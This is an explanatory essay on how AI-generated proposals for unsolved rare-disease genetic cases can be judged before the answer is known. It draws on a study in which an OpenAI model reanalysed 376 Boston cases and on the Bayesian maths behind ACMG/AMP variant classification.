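# Evaluating AI-generated hypotheses before the answer is known: lessons from rare-disease diagnosis

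## Unsolved rare-disease cases and the question they raise

A rare disease affects fewer than one person in 2,000. More than 7,000 rare diseases together affect over 300 million people, and 70 to 80% of these diseases have a genetic cause (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*). Specialists in rare-disease genetics look for the change in DNA that causes a particular patient's illness. The search takes four to eight years on average and often fails. A patient is an *unsolved case* if specialists have analysed their genetic data without confirming a cause. Hospitals keep the data from these cases, reopen some, and occasionally find the cause in that data years later.

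Since 2023, researchers have been testing large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on rare-disease diagnosis, and some have begun to give the models unsolved cases. The models return a *proposal*, a specific explanation that nobody has yet confirmed, and someone then has to evaluate it. The same problem arises in any science where an AI system offers an explanation before there is evidence to confirm it. Geneticists have faced this problem with human proposals for years, and their cases have dates and outcomes that researchers can study.

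### From a genome to a short list

The human genome is about three billion letters long. A laboratory reads a patient's DNA and compares it with a standard reference sequence. Each place where the two differ is a *variant*. A typical person has 4.1 to 5 million variants, according to population figures in *DNA Sequence Analysis in Clinical Medicine, Proceeding Cautiously*. Most are common and almost all are harmless. Keeping only those with a population frequency of 1% or less still leaves about 75,000 per person, as Stenton, O'Leary and colleagues (2024) note in *Critical assessment of variant prioritization methods for rare disease diagnosis*. The geneticist is usually looking for one of these rare variants, or for two if the disease appears only when both copies of a gene are faulty.

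The Deciphering Developmental Disorders (DDD) study shows how the narrowing works. This British and Irish project studied children with severe disorders that earlier tests had not explained. *Genetic diagnosis of developmental disorders in the DDD study* (Wright, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2015) reports on the project's first 1,133 "trios" of a child and both parents. The team sequenced the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, and also tested for larger missing or duplicated stretches of DNA. Software then cut down the list of genetic variants in steps.

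| Variants still on the list | Number per child |
|---|---|
| All variants found | about 80,000 |
| Rare, and altering a protein | about 400 |
| In a gene already tied to a developmental disorder | 30 |
| Of the right kind to cause that gene's disorder | 10 (median) |
| Consistent with the parents' DNA | 1 (median) |

The study filtered out variants that many healthy people carry because they are unlikely to explain a rare and severe illness. It also set aside variants in genes with no known role in development, since one of them might still be the cause but nobody could show it. The fourth row is needed because some genes cause disease when one copy is damaged and others only when both are.

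Sequencing the parents accounts for the last tenfold drop. If a healthy mother carries the same single-copy variant as her sick child, the variant is probably not the cause. The parents' DNA also reveals *de novo* mutations, which the child has but neither parent does. *Large-scale evaluation of outcomes after a genetic diagnosis in children* reports that, among 4,237 children whom the same project later diagnosed, 68% had a dominant disorder caused by a de novo mutation. Sequencing the parents rules out fewer variants when a parent is also ill. Wright and colleagues' software flagged an average of 0.9 variants per child when both parents were unaffected, 3.2 when one was affected and 7.4 when both were.

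A misread DNA letter in the child looks exactly like a new, or de novo, mutation. A child has about 70 de novo mutations across the genome and zero to two in the exome. Yet Pedersen, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Effective variant filtering and expected candidate variant yield*, counted a median of 3,127 apparent de novo mutations per trio with one widely used program, even after some filtering. Stricter rules on read quality, rarity and effect on the protein reduced the list to about 10 candidates per exome and 18 per genome. These totals exclude dominant variants inherited from a parent, which add roughly 100 more per genome.

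### Matching variants to symptoms

Clinicians must then use the patient's symptoms to choose among the few remaining candidates. Software can help only if the symptoms are recorded in a standard form. Most clinics use the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of over 18,000 terms (Dublin Core, *Human Phenotype Ontology*). "Complete cleft of the upper lip", for instance, is HP:5201009. The terms are arranged in a hierarchy, with broad entries such as "abnormality of the cardiovascular system" above narrower ones, so a program can work out that two differently worded findings are closely related. The ontology's maintainers also list the typical features of more than 8,100 rare diseases, and almost all diagnostic software in clinical genetics now uses the ontology, as Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues (2023) report in *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024*.

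A program can then score how well a patient's terms overlap with those of each disease. The score depends on the quality of the coding. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* states that a precise profile improves the ranking of variants, while a coarse one weakens it. Real profiles are often short, and doctors in the British and Irish study most commonly entered four terms per child.

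People still make the final comparison, and they reject most of what the software sends them. Wright and colleagues reviewed 1,696 candidate variants by hand and reported 317 as likely diagnoses, fewer than one in five. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at Boston Children's Hospital for re-examining old cases. A specialist there reviewed 310 variants that an algorithm had scored highly and rejected 169 because the disease did not fit the patient. So a variant can be rare, damaging and in a known disease gene, yet unrelated to the patient's illness.

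### Why about half of patients get no answer

The *diagnostic yield*, the share of examined cases that end in a diagnosis, was 27% in the 1,133 families. Yields are higher elsewhere, but *Solving the unsolved rare diseases in Europe* (Graessner, Zurek and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 50% of patients remain undiagnosed even in expert European centres that routinely sequence exomes. Rockowitz and colleagues put the undiagnosed share at 55 to 67% among patients with a presumed genetic condition.

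*One-Sided Matching Portal (OSMP)*, which presents a tool for finding patients with similar conditions, groups undiagnosed families by why they lack a diagnosis. Some illnesses do not come from a single gene, and current genetic tests are unlikely to resolve them. In other families, the chosen method cannot detect the genetic cause, such as a complex rearrangement of DNA that exome sequencing misses. In others, the variant is in the data, but nobody has yet linked it, or its gene, to disease. A doctor with a negative report generally cannot tell which group a family belongs to, and every single-gene proposal will be wrong for a family in the first group.

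In some unsolved cases, the laboratory found a variant that might explain the disease but could not confirm it. Laboratories accept a variant as disease-causing only if the evidence is strong enough to classify it as *pathogenic* or *likely pathogenic*. When the evidence is too weak to call a variant harmful or harmless, they label it a *variant of uncertain significance*. Of 6,045 patients in the Boston records, 1,303 had a variant that explained their disease, while 2,065, about a third, had one that was either uncertain or not clearly responsible.

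### How old data yield a new answer

The list of known disease genes that Wright and colleagues used grew from 819 genes in July 2012 to 1,128 in November 2013. A child whose disorder came from one of the added genes would have had a negative result with the earlier list and a candidate with the later one, even though the child's data had not changed. Analyzing stored data again with newer knowledge or tools is called *reanalysis*. Best, Fehlberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* that the term has no agreed definition. It can cover describing the patient again, updating the database information about each variant, or ranking the variants again.

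New links between genes and diseases are the largest source of late diagnoses. OMIM, the standard catalogue of genetic disorders, grows by about 200 entries a year. When the Boston programme screened 2,144 patients without a known finding, it sent doctors candidate variants for 42. Rockowitz and colleagues traced 13 of the 42 cases to gene or variant links that researchers had established only after the original test. In nine of the 13, the original laboratory had closed in 2017.

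Sometimes the particular variant was unfamiliar even though the gene was already known. Graessner and colleagues mention a patient with a variant in the gene *ITPR1* whose case stayed unsolved because ClinVar, a public database of variant interpretations, did not list the variant until after the first work-up.

Symptoms change too, or doctors come to see them differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* notes that children's symptoms may become more specific with age. Two of the Boston variants were missing from the first report because the patient's features then overlapped too little with the disease. In a small experiment, Rockowitz and colleagues deleted groups of related symptom terms from patients' files to imitate an earlier stage of illness. The algorithm's scores for variants it had correctly flagged fell by 10%. In one European case, the features were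 so untypical that nobody had suspected a mitochondrial disorder, so nobody had analysed the mitochondria's own DNA. Reanalysis found a disease-causing variant there, and in retrospect the doctors recognised several features that fitted the disorder.

The remaining source is record-keeping. Commercial laboratories usually hold the test data and hospitals the clinical notes, while research groups keep their own files. For five of the Boston patients, a research team already knew of the variant, but no report had reached the hospital's electronic record.

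Reanalysis can also undo an earlier finding. As databases of the general population grow, a suspected variant may turn out to be too common among healthy people to cause a rare disease. Before the new programme began, Boston doctors had asked the testing laboratory to re-examine the cases of 440 patients. The laboratory changed 76 reports. In 64 it added a variant or raised the status of an existing one, in ten it removed a variant or lowered its status, and in two it did both.

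Best and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that reanalysis solves roughly one in ten unsolved cases, yet it is surprisingly rare. Between 2018 and 2021, Australian laboratories performed over 25,000 new genomic tests but only 950 reanalyses. Most of the reanalyses were done because a doctor asked, and doctors' top-ranked reason for asking was that time had passed. *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* (King, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 17,000 Australian patients tested in those years would benefit from a second look. Much of AI's appeal here is that a model can reread thousands of files that no specialist has time to open.

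### Who knows the answer

Scoring a proposal requires a *ground truth*, an accepted answer to compare it with. Whether one exists depends on who knows what at the time.

In some cases the scorer already knows the answer. In 2021 Stenton and colleagues ran a contest in which 16 teams received genome data and coded symptoms from 30 families and tried to name the causal variants. The organisers already had a confirmed diagnosis for 14 of the families and delayed publishing those variants until the contest ended. The best entries put the right variant among their top five guesses in 13 of the 14.

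In other cases, someone already knows the diagnosis, but the people scoring the hypotheses do not. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study in which one of the company's models reread 376 unsolved cases and its suggestions led to 18 diagnoses. Other doctors or researchers had already established seven of the 18, but the study team's records did not include them, so the team still counted those cases as unsolved.

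The other 16 families in the contest were unsolved, and the organisers did not tell the teams how many such families there were. The teams therefore submitted a ranked list of variants, with a probability for each, for every family. When the contest closed, the organisers could grade only the lists for the 14 solved families. Two of the 16 unsolved families later received a diagnosis, after leads from the contest and further laboratory work.

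Accuracy is ordinarily the number of proposals that match the accepted answer, divided by the number of proposals scored. A scorer who has the answers can count the matches. If someone else has the answers, accuracy still has a definite value, but the scorer cannot calculate it until the records are combined and will meanwhile treat some correct proposals as unconfirmed. If nobody has the answer, accuracy is undefined, because the child's illness has a cause but there is no accepted answer to compare proposals with.

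We can only set limits on the share of proposals that will prove right. If laboratories have so far confirmed *c* of *n* proposals and ruled out *r*, that share lies between *c*/*n* and (*n* − *r*)/*n*. With 16 proposals, two confirmed and none ruled out, the range is 12.5% to 100%, which is too wide to serve as a measurement.

Language models would probably score lower on unsolved cases than on solved ones. Nguyen and colleagues pooled 15 studies of language models, covering 39,529 cases with known answers, and found that the models ranked the correct disease first 43.3% of the time. The figure was 52.0% on one collection of test cases and 21.7% on another that had more of the very rarest diseases. One system scored 47.6% on diseases that had appeared in its training data and 7.0% on diseases that had not. In 18 of the 19 evaluations, the reviewers also worried that the test cases, including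 their answers, might have been in the models' training data. Unsolved cases are by definition the ones that specialists could not diagnose, so they probably resemble the harder collections more than the easier ones, but results from solved cases alone can't show how much lower the score would be.

These cases raise the question of what we can say for or against a proposal, and the person or system that made it, on the day it is made and at later dates. The proposal and its proposer need separate judgements because luck, as well as care, affects whether a proposal is right. The date matters because the evidence changes. On the first day, a reviewer can already check whether the variant is rare, whether the parents' DNA fits and whether the disease resembles the patient's. Five years later, a laboratory may have confirmed the proposal, a population database may count against the variant, or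 there may be no further evidence because nobody ran the test. A geneticist who had blamed the *ITPR1* variant at that patient's first work-up would have been right, but would have had no ClinVar entry to cite.

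## A language model's proposals for 376 unsolved cases

Jaech and colleagues published the study of 376 unsolved cases in the journal *NEJM AI* on June 18, 2026. The team came from OpenAI, Harvard University and the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research at Boston Children's Hospital. They used o3 Deep Research, a general-purpose OpenAI model that searches the scientific literature and writes a reasoned report. The team followed the model's proposals through to laboratory tests, so we know how many ended in a diagnosis, but we know much less about the proposals that did not.

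### From the case file to the family

About 5,000 families have enrolled with the Manton Center, and about 2,000 of them still have no diagnosis. Alan Beggs, the center's director and a co-author, gave these figures in a public talk, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). Beggs said that specialists had reviewed many of the cases years ago, with the knowledge of the time, and had never had a chance to go back to them.

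For each case, the team assembled a packet of data that didn't identify the patient. It contained symptom terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, the patient's age and gender, a table of variants, and sometimes a doctor's notes or a descriptive diagnosis. According to OpenAI, the table listed each variant's rarity, its predicted effect on the protein, its ClinVar classification and the quality of the sequencing signal in each available family member. Most packets included data from both parents.

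A patient's full file has perhaps 500,000 rows, according to Beggs. A human analyst removed the common variants before the model received anything, which left roughly 1,000 to 10,000. The Boston model therefore still had most of the choosing to do, compared with the British and Irish project, whose software had cut its list to a median of ten variants per child even before it used the parents' DNA. If the analyst's filter had removed the true cause, the model could find it only through other evidence in the packet.

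The team asked the model for the most plausible molecular explanation. Many diagnostic programs return only a ranked list of genes, but the model had to connect the symptoms, inheritance pattern, variant and literature in an argument that a reviewer could check. The team revised its instructions several times while testing them on solved cases, adding a warning when it noticed a recurring mistake. One warning was that a variant is credible only if enough sequencing reads support it. The team moved on to unsolved cases once the model was getting 80 to 90% of the solved ones right. Beggs said that a report usually names between two and half a dozen possible changes, and "maybe none is the right answer".

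At least two team members then reviewed each candidate under the ACMG/AMP framework, the rules clinical laboratories use to classify variants. The reviewers could see the model's confidence, and they settled disagreements by consensus. For a diagnosis, the variant had to qualify as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and a laboratory certified under CLIA, the US federal standards for testing patient samples, had to confirm it. The clinical team then had to return the result to the family.

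One of these results went to a woman named Kyra. Her mother first noticed a problem when Kyra was nine and could no longer get as low in her karate stances. By 13 she was in a wheelchair and dependent on a ventilator. The team traced her illness to a variant in the gene *HSPB8*. She has a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a disease in which faulty proteins clump together inside muscle fibres and weaken the muscles. A genetic counsellor phoned her with the result about a week before her 28th birthday.

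### Eighteen diagnoses

Eighteen of the 376 cases (4.8%; 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.5%) ended in a diagnosis. The interval accounts for chance variation, but not for how the team chose its cases. The yield ranged from 1.0% among sudden unexpected deaths in childhood to 13.3% in a group of only 15 patients with early psychosis, so a different mix of patients would have changed the overall yield.

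The 4.8% is a share of cases, and the share of *proposals* that led to a diagnosis must be lower. If the model named two to six changes per case, as Beggs's description suggests, it made between about 750 and 2,250 proposals, of which roughly one in 40 to one in 125 led to a diagnosis. This rough estimate may understate the model's usefulness, because a report can lead to a diagnosis even if five of its six proposals are wrong. Some of the other proposals may also turn out to be right. Catherine Brownstein, a geneticist at the Manton Center and another co-author, said in the talk that the team was still investigating many of them.

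The team did not compare the model with a fresh review by specialists, so it is also hard to tell how much the model added. Some of the diagnoses were easy once someone reopened the case. Brownstein described cases in which the model named a known pathogenic variant in a gene that researchers had linked to the disease only after the patient enrolled, which made the diagnosis "plain as day". OpenAI notes that similar reanalysis studies also report single-digit gains in heavily reviewed cases, so the yield is in the usual range.

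An audience member at the talk asked how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning and how much from giving it the right data. Suyash Shringarpure, a statistical geneticist at OpenAI and a co-author, said that bringing the data together was definitely important and that the team had put a lot of effort into curating it, but could not remember whether they had tested any other models. The team has not benchmarked the model on complete medical records or full genome files, though Shringarpure hopes people will eventually use it with them.

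### The missing piece of chromosome 22

In one case, the model proposed a cause that was not listed in the variant table. The patient was a child in the early-psychosis group who had heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems. The model suggested a 22q11.2 deletion, the loss of a stretch of DNA from one copy of chromosome 22, which causes DiGeorge syndrome. It inferred the deletion from the child's symptoms and a run of low-quality variant calls on chromosome 22 in the table. Follow-up genome sequencing confirmed the deletion.

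A deletion can leave this kind of trace because sequencing machines read DNA in many short, overlapping fragments, and at most places about half of them come from each of the two copies of a chromosome. Where one copy is missing, there are about half as many fragments, so there is less evidence for each letter the software reports. The results can also look inconsistent with the parents' DNA, because the child inherited nothing from one of them at that spot.

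Analysts normally discard low-quality calls as probable errors, and the team had warned the model about variants with too few reads. Each call in this run was too weak to believe on its own, but together, in a region where deletions are known to occur, they were evidence of a different kind of change.

A reviewer could have judged this proposal fairly well on the day the model made it. The low-quality calls were in the table, and the deletion was already known to cause disease. Heart defects, immune problems and psychosis each have many possible causes, but DiGeorge syndrome would explain all three together. Sequencing could also settle the question soon afterwards.

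Geneticists can also find such deletions by searching for copy-number variants, which are stretches of DNA that a person has too few or too many copies of. *Comprehensive reanalysis for CNVs in ES data from unsolved rare disease cases* (Demidov, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2024) reports new diagnoses from such a search. The Boston team's one case shows that the model can infer a deletion, but the team did not systematically evaluate large deletions and rearrangements, so we don't know how often the model misses a deletion or proposes one that isn't there.

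### Two genes in one patient

The team asked the model for a single-gene cause, but it sometimes named two genes. For a patient with muscle and neurodevelopmental problems, it proposed variants in *LAMA2* and *FOXP1*. Faults in *LAMA2* cause a muscular dystrophy and faults in *FOXP1* impair intellectual and language development, so this patient probably has two separate disorders. In another case, the model proposed *TTN* and *SRPK3*. OpenAI calls that explanation *digenic*, meaning that variants in two genes together cause one disease.

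These two kinds of explanation need different evidence. If a patient has two separate disorders, a reviewer can assess each variant on its own, as in a single-gene case. In a digenic disease, each variant may be harmless alone, so the reviewer needs evidence about the pair. For instance, relatives who carry only one of the variants should not have the disease, and one who does would count against the proposal.

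Two-gene explanations also require more caution because so many are possible. Ten candidate variants can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 can form 499,500. With that many pairs, one will often seem to explain every symptom of a complicated illness by chance.

Specialists can make the opposite mistake and stop looking after they find one gene. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) describes an early trial on 20 solved cases in which the model gave the recorded diagnosis in 19. In the remaining case, the team found that the model had flagged a second diagnosis that the clinicians had missed, so it counted all 20 as correct. The correction may well be right, but the team looked again at this case because the model's answer differed from the record. This check would not have caught a mistake that the model and the clinicians shared in one of the other 19.

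### False leads, time and cost

The researchers did not measure clinicians' effort, the time saved, the cost, any change in patients' care or how much work the model's false leads caused. OpenAI lists all of these among the study's limitations.

Researchers told ABC News that the model took about six to ten minutes per case (*AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty*, 2026), so it could process all 376 cases in 38 to 63 hours. How much time this saves depends mostly on how long people need to check the results. Brownstein said that a specialist can spend several hours on one variant before realising that it cannot be the cause. At just one hour each, checking 750 proposals would take one person more than four months of full-time work. The model's written reasons may make checking much quicker, but they could also make a wrong proposal harder to dismiss.

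A hospital would need these figures to decide whether to adopt the method. For most clinics, 18 diagnoses would easily justify a few weeks of checking, but they might not justify a year of it if the same specialists could have found as many in that time by rereading the most promising files themselves.

Besides leaving out large deletions and rearrangements, the team did not systematically evaluate repeat expansions, in which a short sequence recurs too many times, or changes deep inside the non-coding parts of genes. It also left out mosaicism, in which only some of a person's cells carry the variant. So when the model found nothing in a case, the cause could still have been genetic.

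Spichak reports that Boston Children's plans to measure time and cost savings, clinicians' effort, false positives and effects on care. OpenAI recommends that studies at several hospitals compare AI-assisted reanalysis with standard practice on new cases. OpenAI has since released newer general-purpose models and GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for the life sciences. The study tested none of these, so its 4.8% yield may understate what current models can do.

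### OpenAI's part in the study

OpenAI supplied the model, helped support the research and employs some of the researchers, including Shringarpure. The OpenAI Foundation, which the company describes as separate, has given the Manton Center a grant for the next stage. The center will use the money to develop a low-cost genetics assistant that can run on any company's models.

The hospital is also an OpenAI customer. Three weeks before the study appeared, OpenAI published a promotional article, *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), which credits the hospital's AI work with more than 40 diagnoses. That figure covers a wider programme than the study, and the article does not give the number of cases examined or define what counted as a diagnosis, so readers cannot calculate a yield from it.

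These ties are a reason for more care with some findings than with others. The count of 18 would be hard to inflate because a certified laboratory had to confirm each diagnosis. The company's interests could more easily have influenced which outcomes the team measured and how it described the results. The figures most likely to make the method look less attractive, those on false leads and reviewers' time, are missing, although OpenAI discloses this.

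Some press coverage made the result look better than it was. ABC News reported that the researchers had run 18 patients' data through the model and solved their cases. Readers would conclude that the model had solved every case it received, but it received 376, and 358 of them remained unsolved.

Spichak's article also cites a more sceptical researcher, Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country, though Viñas is criticising medical AI in general. Viñas says people find it especially hard to learn from evidence when it is poor and uncertainty is high, as with rare diseases. Viñas therefore expects doctors to have more trouble noticing an AI system's errors in these cases than in ordinary ones.

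## What makes a proposed diagnosis count as confirmed

Jaech and colleagues decided in advance that a diagnosis would require a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, confirmation by a certified laboratory, and a result returned to the family. The laboratory test establishes whether the patient has the variant. Returning the result shows that doctors were willing to vouch for the diagnosis, but it adds no evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Its correctness therefore depends mostly on whether the variant was classified correctly.

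### How laboratories classify a variant

Most laboratories follow rules that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published in 2015. The rules sort genetic variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. As *The future role of facial image analysis in ACMG classification guidelines* explains, a reviewer checks the variant against 28 criteria, most of them graded from supporting to very strong. The combination of criteria met determines the class. For example, a variant that meets one strong and one moderate criterion is likely pathogenic.

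In 2018, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues showed in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* that most of the combinations in the rules fit Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The committee that wrote the rules had not considered Bayes' rule. The paper gave each strength of evidence a number, the *odds of pathogenicity*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the variant causes disease than if it doesn't. Each level's number is the square of the number for the level below, so two moderate items of evidence equal one strong one.

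| Strength | Odds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 350 | The variant should destroy the gene's product, in a gene whose loss causes disease |
| Strong | 18.7 | The mutation is de novo, with both parents confirmed |
| Moderate | 4.3 | The variant is absent from population databases |
| Supporting | 2.08 | Software predicts that the variant is harmful |

To combine the evidence, a reviewer multiplies the odds. With *V* very strong, *S* strong, *M* moderate and *P* supporting items, the result is:

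combined odds = 350^(*V* + *S*/2 + *M*/4 + *P*/8)

Evidence that the variant is harmless reduces the exponent, by 1/2 for a strong item and 1/8 for a supporting one. The reviewer also needs a *prior*, the probability that the variant causes disease before anyone looks at this evidence. Then:

probability = (odds × prior) / ((odds − 1) × prior + 1)

The 2015 rules define a variant as likely pathogenic when the probability that it is pathogenic is above 0.90. Tavtigian and colleagues set the threshold for pathogenic at 0.99, which they took from an earlier scheme for cancer genes. Their calculations start from a prior probability of 0.10.

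Suppose a child has a de novo variant (strong) that is absent from population databases (moderate) and that software predicts to be harmful (supporting). The exponent is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, and 350 to that power is about 168. A prior of 0.10 is the same as odds of 1 to 9, so the new odds are 168 to 9. That is a probability of 0.949, which makes the variant likely pathogenic. Without the software's prediction, the probability would be 0.90, right at the threshold for likely pathogenic. Adding another moderate item to the original three would raise the probability to 0.988, just short of the threshold for pathogenic.

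The result depends heavily on the prior. Tavtigian and colleagues chose 0.10 for a laboratory that finds about ten variants in relevant genes and expects one to be the cause. The Boston model received 1,000 to 10,000 variants per patient. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the same evidence gives a probability of only 0.14. This comparison is a little unfair because reviewers cut thousands of variants down to ten by checking rarity and the parents' DNA, which justifies a higher prior. But rarity and de novo status are also two of the three pieces of evidence in the example, so a reviewer who uses them to shorten the list and then counts them in full as new evidence is counting them twice.

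The 2015 rules also contain two inconsistencies. They classify a variant with two strong pieces of evidence as pathogenic, although the formula gives a probability of only 0.975. They classify a variant with one very strong and one moderate piece of evidence as only likely pathogenic, although the formula gives 0.994. Tavtigian and colleagues found no prior and odds that would make all 18 combinations consistent. British guidelines from 2020 correct both inconsistencies, according to a comparison in *Re‐evaluation of missense variant classifications in NF2*, so the same evidence can lead to different classifications in Britain and the United States.

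*Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) replaces the multiplication with addition. A supporting item earns one point, a moderate item two, a strong item four and a very strong item eight. Six points correspond to a probability of 0.90 and ten to 0.994. The child's variant has seven. Points are easier to use, but the prior is no longer visible. ClinGen, a US-funded consortium that sets standards for clinical genetics, is moving to points, though most laboratories still use the 2015 combinations, according to the documentation for *acmg-points*, a program that runs both systems.

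### Four claims behind one word

A doctor who calls a diagnosis confirmed may be claiming that the patient has the variant, that the variant damages the gene, that faults in the gene cause the disease, or that the variant explains this patient's illness. The evidence can be excellent for one of these claims and poor for another.

Whether the patient has the variant is usually the easiest question to settle, because a laboratory can test the DNA again. It is harder to establish whether the variant damages the gene. Researchers can put the variant into cells and measure what the protein does, and the ACMG/AMP rules treat such an experiment as strong evidence if the method is "well-established". *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion* (Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues, 2019) explains how to apply that rule. For most variants nobody has done the experiment,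 so reviewers rely on software.

ClinGen has a separate scale for the link between a gene and a disease. Its experts award up to 12 points for genetic evidence, such as unrelated patients with damaging variants in the gene, and up to six for experimental evidence, such as a mouse with the same fault that develops a similar illness. A total below seven makes the link *limited*, seven to 11 *moderate*, and 12 or more *strong*. A strong link becomes *definitive* once other researchers have replicated it and about three years have passed without convincing evidence against it, so a newly discovered link can't be definitive, however good the data. ClinGen also has grades for links with no evidence, and for *disputed* and *refuted* ones.

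The evidence that a gene causes a disease can be thin even when the variant is certainly present. *C-terminal extension of HSPB6 in a family with myopathy and cataract* proposes *HSPB6* as a muscle-disease gene, mostly on evidence from the patient whose illness it was supposed to explain. A broad gene panel found 29 rare variants in that patient, and the researchers judged a deletion in *HSPB6* to be the best candidate. The patient's mother had also had weak legs, but she and two half-siblings had died, so the researchers could not test whether the variant was inherited along with the illness.

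The Boston model made a similar proposal for a patient with vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment. It attributed the condition to a small deletion in *S1PR1*, a gene for a receptor that helps direct immune cells. OpenAI says this link needs experimental validation, and the team did not count the case among the 18 diagnoses.

Even a pathogenic variant in a well-established gene may not explain a patient's illness. Healthy carriers of a recessive disease, for example, have a pathogenic variant without being ill. A variant may also explain only some of a patient's symptoms. *Stepwise ABC system for classification of any type of genetic variant* (Houge, Laner and colleagues, 2021) proposes grading a variant's effect on the gene separately from its relevance to the patient, which would make it easier to see which claim is weak.

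### Disagreements, downgrades and refuted links

Classifying a variant takes judgment, so laboratories with the same evidence can reach different classes. In a 2016 trial, nine American laboratories used the new rules on 99 variants, with several laboratories assessing each one. The laboratories assessing a variant all chose the same class in 34% of cases, and in 71% after they had discussed their reasons. Some disagreements, such as benign versus likely benign, would make no difference to a patient, but others would decide whether the patient had a diagnosis.

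How a variant is classified also depends on which rules are used. ClinGen's expert panels adapt the general criteria to particular diseases. *Improving genetic diagnosis by disease-specific, ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines for hearing loss* compares the 2015 rules with the 2018 hearing-loss version on the same 169 variants.

| Class | 2015 rules | 2018 hearing-loss rules |
|---|---|---|
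| Pathogenic | 22 | 50 |
| Likely pathogenic | 64 | 40 |
| Uncertain significance | 83 | 77 |
| Likely benign or benign | 0 | 2 |

The number of variants that would count towards a diagnosis rose only from 86 to 90, but at least 28 variants changed class without any change in the patients.

Accepted classifications can also be wrong from the start. Researchers who searched ClinVar in July 2016 found 103 variants that at least one submitter had called pathogenic, even though their frequency in some population was above 5%. Variants that cause severe rare diseases are normally far less common. Best and colleagues note that ClinGen's experts can also overturn a diagnosis by downgrading the link between the gene and the disease.

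The best-known example is Brugada syndrome, an inherited heart-rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. In 2018 a ClinGen panel reviewed 21 genes that researchers had linked to it. The panel upheld only *SCN5A* and classed the other 20 as disputed. A patient whose diagnosis rested on one of those 20 genes lost that explanation, even if the laboratory had read the DNA correctly and the variant did damage the gene.

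Laboratories therefore treat a report as valid for its date. *Systematic reanalysis of genomic data by diagnostic laboratories* (van der Geest, Maeckelberghe and colleagues, 2024) cites guidance from EuroGentest, a European network for genetic testing, that describes a test request as "a contract at a certain point in time". Under this guidance, laboratories are not expected to keep rereading old data, but a laboratory that reclassifies a variant should reissue the report and may have to contact the patient.

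These errors matter for anyone who scores an AI system against accepted diagnoses. If 5% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong, a system that is always right would score 95%, while one that matches the record, mistakes included, would score 100%. A model trained on the same databases that doctors use could easily get some of its score by repeating their mistakes.

The thresholds also give a rough idea of how many confirmed diagnoses are likely to be wrong. If all 18 Boston variants only just reached 0.90, about two would be harmless. If they all only just reached 0.99, there would be about a one-in-six chance that at least one was harmless. These estimates assume that the probabilities are accurate, and they cover only whether the variants cause disease, not whether they explain these patients' illnesses.

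### Kyra's *HSPB8* variant

Kyra's diagnosis, a muscle disease that the Boston team traced to *HSPB8*, is one of the four in the neuromuscular group. OpenAI also reports a "possible phenotype expansion" in this group, meaning that a gene may cause a wider range of illness than doctors had thought. It says that the illnesses seen with damaging variants in *HSPB8* and another gene, *CDK13*, did not perfectly match the genes' best-known disorders, and that more cases and laboratory work are needed to test the idea.

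OpenAI does not say whether the *HSPB8* variant in that passage is Kyra's, but it probably is, because two unrelated *HSPB8* patients in a group of 61 would be surprising. Rashed, Nath and Milone (2025), in *The Spectrum of Small Heat Shock Protein B8 (HSPB8)-Associated Neuromuscular Disorders*, estimate that the gene accounts for about 1% of patients with the inherited nerve disorders it is best known for. Only a few families with the muscle disease are on record.

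If it is the same patient, the team has counted as a diagnosis a finding that it also says needs more research. Those two positions may be compatible. Researchers tied *HSPB8* to nerve disorders in 2004 and to muscle disease only in 2016. OMIM has since added the muscle disease as myofibrillar myopathy type 13. Its usual cause is a *frameshift* variant near the end of *HSPB8*, which changes how the gene's three-letter code is read from that point on. Kyra has a myofibrillar myopathy and a frameshift variant, so her case would fit the newer entry well, though it would be unusual for the nerve disorders.

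Her symptoms began at nine, and the youngest patient that Rashed and colleagues mention was six. But she got worse unusually quickly. She depended on a ventilator by 13, whereas patients in one reported family took roughly ten to 40 years to need one. *Novel HSPB8 mutations in severe early-onset myopathy* (Tedesco, Peric and colleagues, 2025) has since described three more patients, all with breathing problems and two with severe heart disease. So the link between *HSPB8* and this kind of muscle disease looks solid, but it is still unclear how severe the disease can be and how early it can start.

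Two errors are still possible. The first is circular reasoning, in which a researcher cites Kyra's case as evidence that *HSPB8* causes a faster disease, then cites that faster disease as evidence that *HSPB8* explains Kyra's case. Only evidence from other patients can resolve this. The second error is to miss another cause. In OpenAI's public talk, Brownstein, the Manton Center geneticist, raised the possibility that what looks like a wider range of symptoms is a second disorder that nobody has looked for.

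The new *HSPB8* cases also show how much judgement goes into the classification. Tedesco and colleagues call all three variants pathogenic on the same three criteria: the variant destroys the gene's product (very strong), it is de novo (strong) and it is absent from population databases (moderate). Together these give odds of about 28,000. But the variant was not de novo in one of the three patients, who inherited it from an affected mother.

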